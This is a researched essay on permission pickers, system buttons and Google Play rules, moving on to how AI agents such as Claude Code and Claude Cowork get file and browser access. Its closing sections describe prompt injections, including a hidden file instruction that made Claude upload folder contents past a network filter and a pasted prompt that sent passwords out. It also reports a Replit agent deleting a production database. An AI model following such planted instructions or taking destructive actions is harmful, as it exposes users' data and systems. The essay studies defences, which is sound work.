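The dialog also partly addresses the tic-tac-toe objection, because a player's first move would bring up a question about location. The protection is weaker once the user has approved the app for a legitimate feature. For example, a shopping app could get consent through its store finder and later put the same button in a game.

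On Android 16 and earlier, Google's library instead draws an identical-looking button as part of the app, and tapping it opens the ordinary permission prompt.

### Apple's location button

Apple introduced its own location button with iOS 15 in 2021, and Apple's *LocationButton* describes nearly the same arrangement. The first tap brings up a confirmation, and later taps grant one-time authorization without asking again. As on Android, the app receives permission to read the location rather than the location itself, and it loses that permission when the user stops using the app.

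The two systems treat refusal differently. If an iPhone user chooses "Not Now" in the first confirmation, the confirmation appears again the next time they tap the button, according to the programming tutorial *A better way to ask for a one-time user's location*. Even someone who earlier chose "Don't Allow" in the ordinary location prompt can change their mind by tapping the button. Android's help page suggests that after a few refusals, the refusal stands until the user changes the setting. Apple's approach makes a mistaken refusal easier to undo, and because the confirmation appears only after a tap, an app can't use it to pester people who don't tap the button.

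Developers can set the button's colors, corners and text size, and choose from Apple's icons and labels. iOS then checks the button. In a 2021 talk, Apple gave examples that would fail, including white icons on a white background, a button that was too transparent, and a label that no longer fit once the phone was set to German. When the user taps a button that fails, the app's own code still runs, but iOS grants no access.

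Android avoids some of these failures by correcting the colors itself. Apple's stricter approach requires developers to test each button in several languages and text sizes. If they miss a case, the user taps a button that appears to do nothing.

If the user has already allowed the app to read their location while the app is in use, Apple's button behaves like an ordinary button and can't narrow that access.

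### Apple's paste button

The clipboard is sensitive because people copy passwords and private messages. iOS 14 began notifying users when an app read something they had copied in another app and they had given no sign of wanting to paste it. iOS 16 replaced the notice with a prompt that the user must answer before the app can read the content.

Apple's *UIPasteControl* describes a system button that avoids the prompt. The developer specifies a destination, such as a text field, and the clipboard's contents go there when the user taps Paste. The edit menu and the keyboard shortcut for pasting also work without a prompt. Of Apple's buttons, this one is closest to a one-time gadget, since it needs no confirmation on first use and each paste takes another tap.

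*Add FXIOS-6047*, a proposed change to Firefox for iOS, puts the system's paste button in the message that offers to open a copied link. Firefox had been reading the clipboard by itself to make this offer. With the button, it reads the clipboard only after the user taps, so it can't inspect the link first to decide whether to make the offer.

Apple says that the system checks that the button "was visibly displayed and tapped", and that the button needs enough contrast and must not be behind other elements. Developers have found this check hard to satisfy. One wrote on Apple's forum, in *UIPasteControl still asks for permission when it's not the first one*, that a second paste button kept bringing up the prompt. Someone replied that the control is sensitive to items drawn close to it. The developer redesigned the screen, and the prompt stopped appearing only when the button no longer touched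 its neighbors.

Another developer, quoted in the blog post *Extra iOS 16 Paste Prompts* (2022), complained that Apple enforced rules it hadn't documented. Unclear rules also weaken security, because users who see a prompt after tapping a genuine Paste button learn that such prompts are meaningless, and developers have less reason to adopt the button. Still, when it's unclear whether a tap was genuine, showing a prompt is better than granting access or ignoring the user.

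The label "Paste" also describes the action but doesn't show which text is on the clipboard. Someone who copied an address in the morning and a password at noon may tap Paste expecting the address.

### Apple's contact access button

The contact access button lets the user add people to the limited list of contacts that iOS 18 lets an app read. Apple's *ContactAccessButton* describes how it works inside an app's search screen. As the user types a name, the app passes the text to the button, which looks for matching contacts that the app can't yet read. If it finds one, it shows that person's name and photo, so the user knows exactly whom a tap will add to the list. If it finds several, a tap opens a window where the user chooses.

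The app can't see the button's contents, so it doesn't learn who matched until the user taps. But the app supplies the search text, which could be something the user never typed. An app that wanted a doctor's phone number could make the button search for "Dr". The name on the button protects the user from this trick, so it must be legible. In Apple's example, tapping a partly cut-off button with light gray text on a white background grants no access.

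If the app has no access to contacts yet, the first tap brings up a simplified prompt for limited access. After that, tapping a single match grants access to it. If the user has denied the app access, the button offers to allow it. The button doesn't appear if the app can already read every contact.

Of the three buttons, this one has the clearest request, but its access also lasts the longest, because the contact stays on the app's list until the user changes it.

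### Permission buttons in web pages

On the web, a page's script can trigger a location prompt as soon as the page opens, before visitors know why the site needs their location. To limit such prompts, Chrome blocks a site's requests, initially for a week, after the user has dismissed its prompt three times. During the block, the site's own location button silently stops working, even for users who now want the feature.

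Google's proposed solution was a page-embedded permission control, a button that the browser draws inside the page. Chrome for Developers' *Introducing the &lt;geolocation&gt; HTML element* (2026) describes its development. From version 126 to 143, Chrome tested a general `<permission>` element for the camera, microphone and location in a public origin trial, which lets websites sign up to use an unfinished feature. Apple and Mozilla objected that one element for such different resources would be too complex. Google therefore replaced it with separate elements, starting with `<geolocation>` in Chrome 144 in January 2026. A trial of a `<usermedia>` element for the camera and microphone began in the same version.

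Clicking the new element still opens a permission prompt, and if the user agrees, Chrome passes the location directly to the page. If the site already has permission, a click fetches a fresh location without asking. The site can also set the element to fetch the location as soon as it loads, or to keep reporting it as the user moves, so once the user has given permission, access no longer depends on clicks. The click mainly determines when Chrome asks, which makes the element closer to a better-timed prompt than to user-driven access control.

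Chrome's rules for the button's appearance are similar to those on phones. The text must have a contrast of at least 3:1 with the background, and the colors must be opaque. The site can't make the button too large or too small, distort it, or use negative margins to slide it under other content.

Three companies reported results from the trial of the older, general element:

| Company | Reported result |
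|---|---|
| Zoom, video calls | 46.9% fewer errors when turning on the camera or microphone |
| Immobiliare.it, property listings | 20% more successful attempts to share a location |
| ZapImóveis, property listings | 54.4% of users with a previous block managed to lift it |

These figures suggest that the button helps people who want a feature and can't get it to work, but they provide little evidence about privacy. Although Google set out to test whether the button improved users' trust and decisions, all three companies measured how often a site got access. Chrome's account gives no sample sizes, and the ZapImóveis figure has no comparison group, so nobody can tell how many of those users would have lifted the block without the button. A test of decisions would have to check whether people who shared their location had meant to, for example by asking them afterwards or counting how many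 withdrew permission within a week.

The trial was also small, with a limit of 0.5% of Chrome page loads. In *Requests two changes for the existing Permission Element (PEPC) Origin Trial*, Le (2025) asked to raise the limit to about 5%, but only in September 2025, near the trial's end.

When Google proposed releasing the element in November 2025, Chromestatus's *Intent to Ship* (2025) listed Mozilla as positive and Apple's WebKit team as having no position. No other browser maker was known to have adopted it. Microsoft's *Page Embedded Permission Control* lists a trial of the older control in Edge that ran until February 24, 2026. Yoav Weiss of Shopify, who approved the release, reported worries at a web standards meeting that the styling rules might be too tight, which could keep sites from using the element. Websites can still call the older interface, which works in other browsers and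 lets them draw any button they like.

### How they compare with the 2012 gadgets

| Control | What the developer can change | What disables it | Published activation delay | How long access lasts | Prompts that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 gadget | A few options, such as color and size | Transparency or anything covering it | At least 200 milliseconds | One use, a session or permanently | None |
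| Android location button | Colors, outline, shape, size; five labels or none | Anything covering it, or too small a size | None | The session | First tap, or first few |
| Apple location button | Colors, corners, text size; preset icons and labels | Poor contrast, transparency, text that doesn't fit | None | Until the user stops using the app | First tap |
| Apple paste button | Colors, corners; icon, text or both | Poor contrast or overlapping items | None | One paste | None, if it passes the checks |
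| Apple contact access button | Fonts, colors, caption, photo size | Poor contrast, clipping or anything covering it | None | Until the user changes the list | First tap, if the app has no access yet |
| Chrome `<geolocation>` | Colors and size, within limits | Poor contrast or transparency | None in the launch guide | As long as the site's permission lasts | After a click, unless the site has permission |

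Apple and Google may well enforce a delay before a newly displayed button accepts taps without documenting it, since Apple left other rules for its paste button undocumented. If they don't, an app could display a button just as the user is about to tap something else, so that the tap lands on the button.

For the location buttons, the first-use dialog would catch a badly timed tap unless the user had already approved the button in that app. The paste button has no such dialog, so one badly timed tap would give the app whatever the user last copied.

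## Access that no single action can grant, and the rules for exceptions

A weather app may update its forecast before the phone's owner wakes up, and a spam filter has to check each text message as it arrives. Nobody taps anything at those moments, so a picker or system button can't grant the access. How much this matters depends on how many apps need such access. Roesner and colleagues tried to measure that number when they designed access control gadgets.

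### What 100 Android apps needed

The researchers took the 50 most popular paid apps and the 50 most popular free ones from Android's app store on November 3, 2011. For each sensitive resource in an app's manifest, they went through the app's menus until they found the feature that used it. The resources included the camera, location, microphone, phone calls, text messages, contacts and calendar. They counted 143 accesses in total. Reading contacts and editing them, for example, counted as two.

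| Kind of access | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| UI-coupled, for one use or a session | 89 (62%) | Finding the user's position on a map |
| Scheduled | 11 (8%) | Updating a weather forecast |
| Permanent | 12 (8%) | Receiving text messages |
| Unrelated to the app's main function | 11 (8%) | Advertising |
| Unknown purpose | 20 (14%) | |

The 62% probably understates how often a user's action is enough, because the total includes 31 accesses that were unrelated to the app's main function or had no known purpose. Of the other 112, 79% were UI-coupled. All 11 accesses unrelated to the app's main function were to location.

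Ninety-one apps needed only UI-coupled access for their intended features. The researchers argue that four of the other nine could also do without permanent access.

Three of the four needed access only on a schedule. For these, Roesner and colleagues proposed a schedule gadget, a system control in which the user sets when or where an app gets access, such as every 12 hours for a backup. Users already enter such conditions in the app's own settings, but entering them in the gadget would let the system refuse access whenever the conditions aren't met. The researchers don't list it among the gadgets they built.

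The fourth app only had to display information. A replacement home screen, for instance, can show the user's next appointment without reading the calendar. It could leave a space for the calendar app to draw the appointment in, though it would then have less control over how the appointment looks.

The last five apps responded to events. Antivirus apps and replacement messaging apps have to receive incoming texts, and some calling apps intercept outgoing calls to send them over the internet. The researchers found no way to avoid giving these five permanent access, so they counted 95 of the 100 apps as able to work without it.

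The step from 91 to 94 is weaker than it looks because a schedule limits when an app can read something but not how much it reads. A weather app that reads the location once each morning would hold much less revealing data than one that tracks it continuously. But a backup app that copies every file twice a day ends up with about the same files as one with permanent access.

The sample is also old and contains only popular apps. The study leaves out the photo library, which Android did not yet protect. The researchers counted which kinds of access apps needed, not how often apps used them, so an app that reads the location every minute counts the same as one that reads it once a month. Their result is therefore compatible with the field study that Petracca and colleagues cite, in which most operations happened with the screen off or the app in the background.

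For apps that need permanent access, Roesner and colleagues suggested extra confirmation prompts and longer, stricter reviews by app stores. They thought this was practical because few apps would need such access. Google Play now does something similar.

### When people think apps have access

The researchers also ran two online surveys to test whether access tied to user actions matches what people expect. In the first, over 40% of the 139 participants wrongly believed that an app could read the clipboard only when the user pasted something. This was the most common answer, but the paper overstates it by attributing the belief to "most users".

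In the second survey, 186 people saw screenshots of real Android apps that used the location, the camera or text messages. For each app, they answered when it *could* use the resource and when it *should* be able to. On average across the three resources, most people believed the app could not use the resource before they pressed the relevant button, and should not be able to. But Android's install-time permissions had no such limit.

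Location was the exception, because most participants realized that apps could read it without any action by the user. Most still thought apps shouldn't, but people were less concerned about location than about the camera or text messages. The researchers suggest that people may better understand the consequences of unwanted photos and texts, or consider them riskier.

Two scenarios involved access with no button press. In one, an app showed a reminder whenever the user reached a chosen place. Of the participants, 69% recognized that the app needed permanent access to the location, and 59% thought it should have that access. In the other, an app sent a text after a missed call. Here, 62% wrongly believed that the system let the app send texts only after a missed call, and 74% thought it should work this way. Many people had in effect assumed that Android already had something like a schedule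 gadget.

These surveys are good evidence that Android's permissions didn't match people's beliefs, but weaker evidence of what people would choose, because respondents could say that an app should have less access without giving anything up. The participants in the second survey were also mostly men (154 of 186), and people were more protective of text messages if they had already answered questions about the camera or location.

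### How Google made the photo picker compulsory

Google introduced Android's photo picker in 2022 but did not require developers to use it. According to Android Authority's *Google Play will force many apps to use Android's Photo Picker*, most kept using the older file chooser or their own pickers, which required access to the whole library. Few switched even after Google extended its picker to older phones and added photos from Google Photos.

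In October 2023 Google announced that apps in its store could keep the broad photo and video permissions only if a core feature depended on them, as in a gallery app. On September 18, 2024, Google began prompting developers to remove the permissions or submit a declaration explaining why they needed them. Developers who did neither by the end of October would be unable to update their apps unless they asked for more time. The last extensions ended on May 28, 2025, according to Google's *Understanding restricted permissions with minimum scope alternatives*. Since then, Google has been able to remove any app that breaks the rule. The page doesn't give the number of apps removed or declarations refused.

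Developers had reasonable complaints about the picker, which in late 2024 had no search, couldn't sort or filter photos, and offered no quick way to select many at once. An app whose own picker had these features got worse for its users when it switched, but having a better picker did not by itself qualify an app for an exception.

Google replies that broad access to stored photos invites abuse, and that an app holding fewer photos has less to leak. It also points out that the picker gains features without developers changing their code. The rule allows apps to use other system pickers instead.

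Google lets an app request access to text messages and call logs only if the user has made it the phone's default app for messages, calls or assistance, with some exceptions. The app must stop using that access when the user chooses another default. This rule covers the replacement messaging apps in the 2011 survey. Users choose a default app for their own purposes, and the choice shows which app they want to have this role. But it does little to limit the data, because the app can then request access to every message.

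### Contacts and location, now due in January 2027

Google announced similar rules for contacts and precise location on April 15, 2026. In *Boosting user privacy and business protection with updated Play policies*, Manuel (2026), a Google product manager, wrote that only apps that can't function without the broad contacts permission would be allowed to use it. Apps that let users invite a friend or share something would have to use the contact picker or an alternative such as the share sheet.

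Both rules were due to take effect on October 28, 2026, and Google's policy timeline still listed that date at the end of July. Google's *Policy Deadlines* now lists January 27, 2027, and on November 18 Guyot (2026) reported the same new date for the location rule in *Android 17*. As of early December 2026, Google therefore isn't enforcing either rule, although some of its help pages still mention October. Manuel announced that, from October 27, automatic checks would warn developers about likely violations before they submit an app.

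The rules also won't cover many apps at first, because they apply only to apps that target Android 17 or later. Developers choose which version an app targets, and an app that targets Android 16 can run on an Android 17 phone. In *Google Play Contacts Policy 2027 for Capacitor*, robingenz (2026) points out that Google Play raises the minimum target for updates every year, so any app still being maintained will eventually have to comply. Developers can get an automatic 30-day extension.

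According to that guide, which was written for users of a contacts plugin, an app on Android 16 and earlier that lets the user pick a whole contact gets no phone number or email address unless it also has the broad permission. The app can instead have the user pick a single phone number, email address or postal address, which works without the permission on every version. That is enough for sending an invitation, but not for an app that needs both a phone number and an email address.

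Google has contradicted itself about whether the location button is compulsory. In its April notice, Google (2026) called the button the "recommended minimum scope" for precise location, and its page of deadlines still does. But *Minimum Scope*, its help page about the button, labels it mandatory for apps that target Android 17 or later, and its updated timeline says these apps "must now implement" it.

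The full policy in Google's *Preview* of the April 2026 rules requires an app targeting Android 17 or later to use the location button if it needs precise location only for one-time actions that the user starts. The word "recommended" appears only in summaries, and the full policy takes precedence over them, according to the same page. An app that can work with an approximate location doesn't need the button. An app that needs precise location continuously, such as a navigation app, can keep the ordinary permission if Google accepts its declaration.

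The declaration form for location also covers apps that act when the user enters or leaves an area, such as one that shows a reminder at the grocery store. In Roesner and colleagues' design, the user would grant this access by setting the reminder in a schedule gadget. Google instead requires the developer to justify a broad permission.

Google is extending the approach to edits. To change one contact, an app currently needs permission to change all of them. Schenck (2026) explains in *Android is locking down permissions to keep your contacts safe* that a malicious app could therefore replace a relative's number with a scammer's. With Android 18, Google plans to have ordinary apps add or edit one contact at a time. Apps that make bulk changes will need a new permission, and from August 25, 2027, their developers will have to justify that permission to Google.

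### Who may still read the whole address book

Google's form for the contacts permission lists eleven uses, plus "Other". A listed use isn't automatically exempt, because every developer has to explain why the picker is insufficient. One of the eleven is letting a user select contacts to invite, which Google says elsewhere on the page typically doesn't justify the permission.

Many of the uses resemble the difficult cases from 2011. A call blocker has to respond when the phone rings, a backup app runs when nobody is selecting contacts, and a dialer displays the contact list. A keyboard that corrects names needs those names before the user types them.

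Google also lists friend matching among the features that typically need the permission. Social apps on Android can therefore probably keep collecting address books, which is a much better outcome for them than Nikita Bier feared from Apple's change. The developers have a real argument, because users can't select the friends who already use an app without knowing who they are. But matching also sends the app the numbers of all the contacts who don't use it. Google prohibits apps from publishing or disclosing non-public contact details without permission from the people they belong to. This rule gives those people more protection than a picker does, but the app still receives their details.

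The form also lists personal assistants, which it describes as "AI-driven agents that require deep access to contacts databases" to carry out commands such as "Send an email to". Google doesn't list them as an example of apps that typically need the permission, so their developers may face a harder review than developers of backup apps.

This exception differs from the others because the user does act. Someone who tells an assistant to email Priya has specified one person, about as clearly as if they had tapped Priya's name in a picker. But the assistant receives the command, and Android has no information about which contact the user meant, so the assistant needs access to the address book to find Priya's email address. By listing this use, Google concedes that its picker can't turn a spoken or typed request into access to one contact, and it accepts a broad permission instead.

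Broad permission is sometimes justified. Someone driving can't use a picker, and "call my sister" may require the assistant to search by relationship instead of name. But the two commands on Google's form each concern a single contact, while the permission covers every contact for as long as the assistant keeps it. If an email tricks the assistant into following a stranger's instructions, the assistant can expose the whole address book. A system service that searched the address book and returned only the matching contact would reduce the damage. Apple's contact access button already does part of this, though it still needs a tap.

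Google is stricter about letting agents operate the phone. Android's Accessibility API lets apps read the screen and press buttons for people with disabilities, and an agent could use it to control other apps. Google's *Preview* of its October 2025 changes prohibits apps from using the API to plan and carry out actions autonomously, starting January 28, 2026. Google is concerned, among other things, that such apps could get around Android's privacy controls and act without the user's knowledge. The rule also protects pickers and system buttons, which rely on a person tapping them.

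### Nextcloud and access to all files

Nextcloud makes an app that copies files from a phone to a server that users can run themselves. In September 2024 Google refused an update to the Android app and told Nextcloud to give up the app's access to all files. Nextcloud appealed several times, then released a version that uploaded only photos and videos. It made the dispute public in May 2025. According to Nextcloud, about a million people used the app from Google's store.

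Google had suggested two replacements, MediaStore and the Storage Access Framework. Nextcloud correctly said that MediaStore, an interface to the phone's media files, was no use for other files. It said that the Storage Access Framework, Android's system file chooser, was only for offering Nextcloud's own files to other apps, and that the reviewer had misunderstood the product.

That objection is only partly right, because Nextcloud could have asked users to select whole folders to upload. But Android doesn't let users select the Download folder or the top level of the phone's storage, so the chooser isn't adequate for someone who wants to back up everything on the phone.

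Google's rules also seem to support Nextcloud. Google's *Use of All files access (MANAGE_EXTERNAL_STORAGE) permission* lets backup apps that automatically read several folders use the permission, subject to review. It also allows temporary exceptions when the alternatives would seriously harm an app's main features. It rules out the permission for apps that only need media files or files the user selects one by one, but an app that automatically uploads every type of file needs more access than that.

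On May 15, 2025, Google offered to restore the permission. TechRadar's *Google backs down and restores Nextcloud app permission* attributes the decision to the public criticism. Private appeals had failed for months, which supports that explanation but doesn't prove it. Nextcloud said Google had cited security, but that nobody at Google had raised a security concern about the feature before.

### The power to decide who is exempt

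Nextcloud also accused Google of favoring itself, because Google's own apps and those of other large companies kept the permission. Google runs a competing storage service, so it had an interest in the outcome, but that doesn't show it acted on that interest. A reviewer who misunderstood the app could have made the same decision, and Nextcloud described the replies as copied and pasted.

The conflict of interest will grow as more permissions require Google's approval. Google's Contacts app, for example, will still be able to edit many contacts at once, and Google will decide which competing apps can do the same. A small company whose app loses a permission may lose its customers before an appeal succeeds. Nextcloud and about 40 other organizations complained to the European Union in 2021 about similar conduct, and four years later the complaint had produced no result.

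In Google's defense, the voluntary approach had failed because developers kept requesting whole photo libraries when a picker would have been enough, and users had no practical way to stop them. The published rules apply to companies of all sizes, and Google allows further exceptions in rare cases where an important feature has no alternative. An approved app still has to show the ordinary permission prompt, so the user can still refuse access.

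Developers can also distribute an app outside Google Play. Nextcloud kept full uploads in the version it published on F-Droid, an alternative Android store, because the restriction was a Google Play rule and not part of Android. But the company didn't expect most of its users to switch to that version.

Requiring a picker is justified where it gives an app all the access it needs, because the app would otherwise get broad access it doesn't need. Decisions about backup, friend matching and AI assistants are harder, and there Google has to judge a developer's explanation in private. If Google published each approval and refusal with a short reason, including those for its own apps, outsiders could check whether it treats its competitors fairly.

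## Giving an agent files, folders and browser tabs by choosing them

Google's exception for AI assistants concerns a single address book, but an agent preparing a tax return may need bank statements, a payslip, last year's return, and a receipt it learns about only from one of the statements. Pickers and prompts both work best when an app needs one thing at a predictable moment. An agent needs many things, and the agent and the user might not know at the start which ones.

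Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, argue that a list of permissions written before a task starts can never be complete, because new subgoals come up during the work and the agent has to change its plan. Asking the user about each step produces too many questions. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a request to rework a login module can trigger dozens of prompts, one for each file change, command and call to an outside service.

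Pickers have a different problem, because people often use an agent to avoid finding the files themselves, and a picker makes them do part of that work. If the picker appears twenty minutes into the task, they may also not be at their desk to respond.

### How closely people read an agent's prompts

At first, Claude Code read files freely but asked before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Users approved about 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%. Phone users in the study by Cao and colleagues refused requests more than five times as often.

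If 97% of requests are harmless, a careful reader will approve 97% of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. An experiment that Anthropic reported with the August figure is better evidence that they have. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

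Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing the prompts with an automated reviewer, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers had no project of their own to protect, which may have made them less careful. But even if they had caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still have missed most of them. The decline within sessions is less certain, because the people who reached 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the start.

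Many users had already found ways around the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips every prompt, and nearly half of the active command-line users had written a standing rule that allows certain commands. Many of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They advise against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since the approvals may only reflect fatigue.

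Users were much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presented for approval. They may have disliked the approach rather than seen a danger, but they were at least reading the plans.

Since August 14, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have sent actions to the automated reviewer by default. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other apps. The reviewer decides whether to allow an action partly by inferring permission from the user's instructions.

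### One folder instead of many questions

Anthropic had already reduced prompts by another method, sandboxing. Its *Beyond permission prompts*, from October 2025, reports an 84% reduction in internal use. The operating system lets the agent's shell commands change files only in the folder where the developer started Claude Code. The commands can reach the internet only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that allows approved sites and asks the user about new ones. Within these limits, they run without prompts.

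Developers start Claude Code in a project's folder because they want to work on that project, and the system treats this as permission for the changes that commands make there. That one choice can replace many prompts. By Anthropic's figure, someone who would have answered 100 prompts answers about 16. Anthropic gives no sample size, and the figure doesn't measure prevented harm.

Choosing a folder restricts Claude Code less than a user might assume. By default, sandboxed commands can still read files outside the folder. The sandbox also covers only shell commands, so Claude Code's built-in file tools and its connections to other services run outside the sandbox, according to Anthropic's documentation.

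A folder can also contain settings that make Claude Code run commands automatically. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let a folder's contents take effect before the user had said whether they trusted the folder. A developer who opened a stranger's code to review it could run the stranger's commands just by starting Claude Code there. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before processing these settings.

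Wang and colleagues count choosing a folder as scope configuration, which also includes limits on services and network addresses. Of the 21 deployed agent systems they examined as of April 2026, 16 had scope configuration, 15 asked for approval at run time, and 14 let users write rules for the agent. At least ten therefore combined scope configuration with approval prompts.

The count covers only which features exist, not how narrowly people set them. According to Wang and colleagues, scopes tend to widen because each click on "always allow" adds a permission and nothing later removes it. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database, which Wang and colleagues attribute to a scope that gave the agent write access to live systems during a development task. The written rules are also weak, because in deployed systems they are mostly plain-language instructions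 that nothing enforces except the agent's own compliance.

### Attachments, links and tabs

Attaching a file to a request is the closest thing to a powerbox, because the user picks the file and hands it over in one act. The release notes for Anthropic's desktop app (Anthropic, 2026) describe a version for companies in which Claude can run code to analyze attached spreadsheets and presentations. The sandbox for that code is limited to the session's attachments. An attachment is usually a copy, so the agent can't damage the original.

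When a user mentions a document by name, the effect depends on what the agent can already read. If it can read the whole folder, the name identifies which file to open but doesn't change the agent's access, much like the file identifier that Microsoft's OneDrive picker returns. If the agent has no access, some other software has to work out which file a phrase like "last year's return" refers to before it can grant access.

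Web addresses are easier because each one identifies a page exactly. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*, the web fetch tool in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, can open only search results and addresses the user has shared. Pasting a link therefore both identifies the page and permits the tool to fetch it. Allowing search results gives the user much less control, since the user hasn't chosen any of them.

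Sharing a browser tab takes even less effort. When someone runs a Cowork session in Chrome's side panel, Claude can see the page they are on, even if it is behind a login. Anthropic advises users to be deliberate about which tabs are open. Unlike a file, a tab can change completely after the user shares it. Someone who opens the panel to ask about a news article may then go to their bank's website in the same tab.

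Cowork can also operate other programs on the user's computer by taking screenshots and clicking. It asks for permission before using each application, and that permission covers everything displayed in any of the application's windows. If Claude clicks a link in a permitted application, the link can open in another application that the user never approved.

Some agents offer no such choice. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents, including ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a browser on a remote computer. They found no way to set permissions for that browser. The agent used Gmail there without the approval that ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required.

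### Withdrawing a folder from Claude Cowork

When a user connects a folder to Cowork, Claude can read, create and change files anywhere inside it, but it has to ask separately before permanently deleting one. Anthropic's *Desktop and filesystem access* describes the same arrangement for companies, with administrators able to restrict which folders employees may attach.

Claude Cowork originally enforced the user's choice by running the agent in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the real one, which contained the connected folder but not the user's other documents. But Cowork stopped working whenever the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the agent out and kept the virtual machine only for code that the agent runs. Checks in the app itself then determined which files the agent's own tools could open, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture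 overview*. Such checks have to find a file's real location first, because a link inside the chosen folder can lead to a file elsewhere.

On individual plans, tasks started since October 6 run on Anthropic's servers. These tasks reach connected folders through the desktop app, and Cowork checks each local file against the user's permissions before using it. Anything Claude opens goes to Anthropic's servers for processing.

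In late May and early June 2026, Michael and Roesner found no permanent way to revoke Cowork's access to a folder other than using the operating system's own controls, where available, or uninstalling the app. A new session started without the old permissions, but the old session stayed in the app's history and still had its access when reopened. This included permission to delete files, even though Cowork's prompt had suggested that starting a new task would end that permission.

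That finding is now partly out of date. On June 23 Anthropic added a way to delete Cowork sessions, which should also remove any access that depended on reopening them. Users can also change which folders are available to new sessions in a project (a group of related tasks). Closing the desktop app cuts a cloud session off from local folders (Anthropic, *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud*), but only until the app is open again.

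None of these lets someone remove one folder from a task and continue with the rest. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* describes no control for this, and Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) list none up to November 12. So the main complaint probably still holds, though nobody appears to have repeated the test since Cowork moved to the cloud.

Even a working off switch would not take back what Claude had already read. Since August, information from a cloud task has also been able to enter Claude's memory and reappear in later chats. Users who don't want this have to turn memory off before sending the task's first message.

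### Six files out of 240

Suppose a folder holds 240 documents and a tax task needs six of them. In the table, each click is one action, including the clicks that open a selection window and confirm the choice.

| Method | User's actions | Files the agent can read | Of these, not needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the six files | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Copy the six files to a new folder and connect it | 12 | 6 | 0 |
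| Choose the whole folder | 3 | 240 | 234 |
| Prompt per file, if the agent requests only the right six | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Prompt per file, if the agent has to check every file | 240 | Up to 240 | Up to 234 |

Choosing the six files takes only five more clicks than choosing the folder, and it keeps the other 234 documents private. But the user also has to know which six files the task needs and find them among the 240, which may take longer than everything else in the table.

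The fourth row, where the prompts look just as good, applies only if the agent can recognize the right files by name. If the files have names like "scan_0417.pdf", it has to open them to find out what they are. Suppose the user approves 97% of these prompts regardless of what is in the file. The agent then reads about 233 of the 240 files, nearly as many as if the user had chosen the folder, and the user has clicked 80 times as often.

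The folder has another advantage if one of the six documents refers to a seventh, because the agent can open that one too. With chosen files, the agent has to wait for the user to open the window, select the new file and confirm, which might not happen until morning if the agent is working overnight.

Giving Claude access to 234 extra files does little harm if they are old electricity bills, but could do a great deal if they include medical letters or a list of passwords. Anthropic recommends a dedicated working folder, as in the second row of the table, and setting one up is worth the 12 clicks if the original folder contains anything sensitive. Connecting the original folder also normally lets Claude change all 240 documents, though preparing a tax return doesn't require changing any. Cowork's read-only mode for folders would suit this task better.

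A picker designed for agents could reduce the searching a user has to do. A search program on the user's computer would look through the folder and open a picker with six suggested files already selected. The user would correct and confirm the list, and the agent would receive only those files. The search program would have to read all 240 documents, so it would need to be trusted not to pass anything else to the agent.

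Confirming a list of suggested files is weaker evidence of what the user wants than finding the files themselves, because someone in a hurry may accept the list without reading it. But it is one decision about a whole task, like reviewing the plans that Claude Code users often rejected, so it is more promising than 240 separate prompts. Only a test could show whether people notice a wrong file on the list.

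### When a chosen file contains instructions

Choosing a file shows that the user wants the agent to read it, not that they want the agent to follow any instructions in it. Language models receive both the user's instructions and the documents as text, and can confuse the two. In a prompt injection, an agent wrongly follows an instruction in the material it reads. One of the six tax documents might be an invoice from a stranger, with a hidden instruction to send the other five to an outside address.

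Outside researchers reported an attack of this kind on Cowork. A malicious file in the user's chosen folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to that account. Cowork's network filter allowed the upload because it went to Anthropic's address, which Cowork needs to work. Anthropic then changed the filter to reject requests to that address unless they carry the session's own credentials.

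The virtual machine worked correctly, and Claude read only files in the folder the user had chosen. Choosing fewer files would have limited the damage. In the tax example, the attacker could get at most six files instead of 240, though six tax documents may be enough to steal someone's identity.

Users can also paste in an attack themselves. In February 2026, in an authorized security exercise, a researcher at Anthropic emailed a colleague a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions. One step told Claude to read the colleague's cloud password file and send its contents to an outside server. The colleague ran the prompt, and Claude sent the passwords in 24 of 25 repeat runs. Because the instruction came from the user, comparing the agent's actions with the user's request would not reveal anything suspicious. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's environment would have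 helped, such as keeping the password file out of reach and blocking the outgoing message.

Models have become much better at resisting instructions hidden in files and web pages. Trajectory Labs, a company that ran tests for Anthropic, tried 72 such attacks ten times each against three recent Claude models with the automated reviewer on, and none succeeded. But Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older model, and a real attacker can keep adjusting to the current one. On another benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5% to 6% when the attacker had 100 attempts and could adapt.

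### Limits on where the data can go

Choosing which files an agent gets limits what it can read but not what it can do with the contents, so the system also has to control where the agent can send data. Anthropic explains in its account of sandboxing that file limits and network limits depend on each other. An agent with free network access can leak any secret it can read, and one that can change any file can alter the system to escape its network limits.

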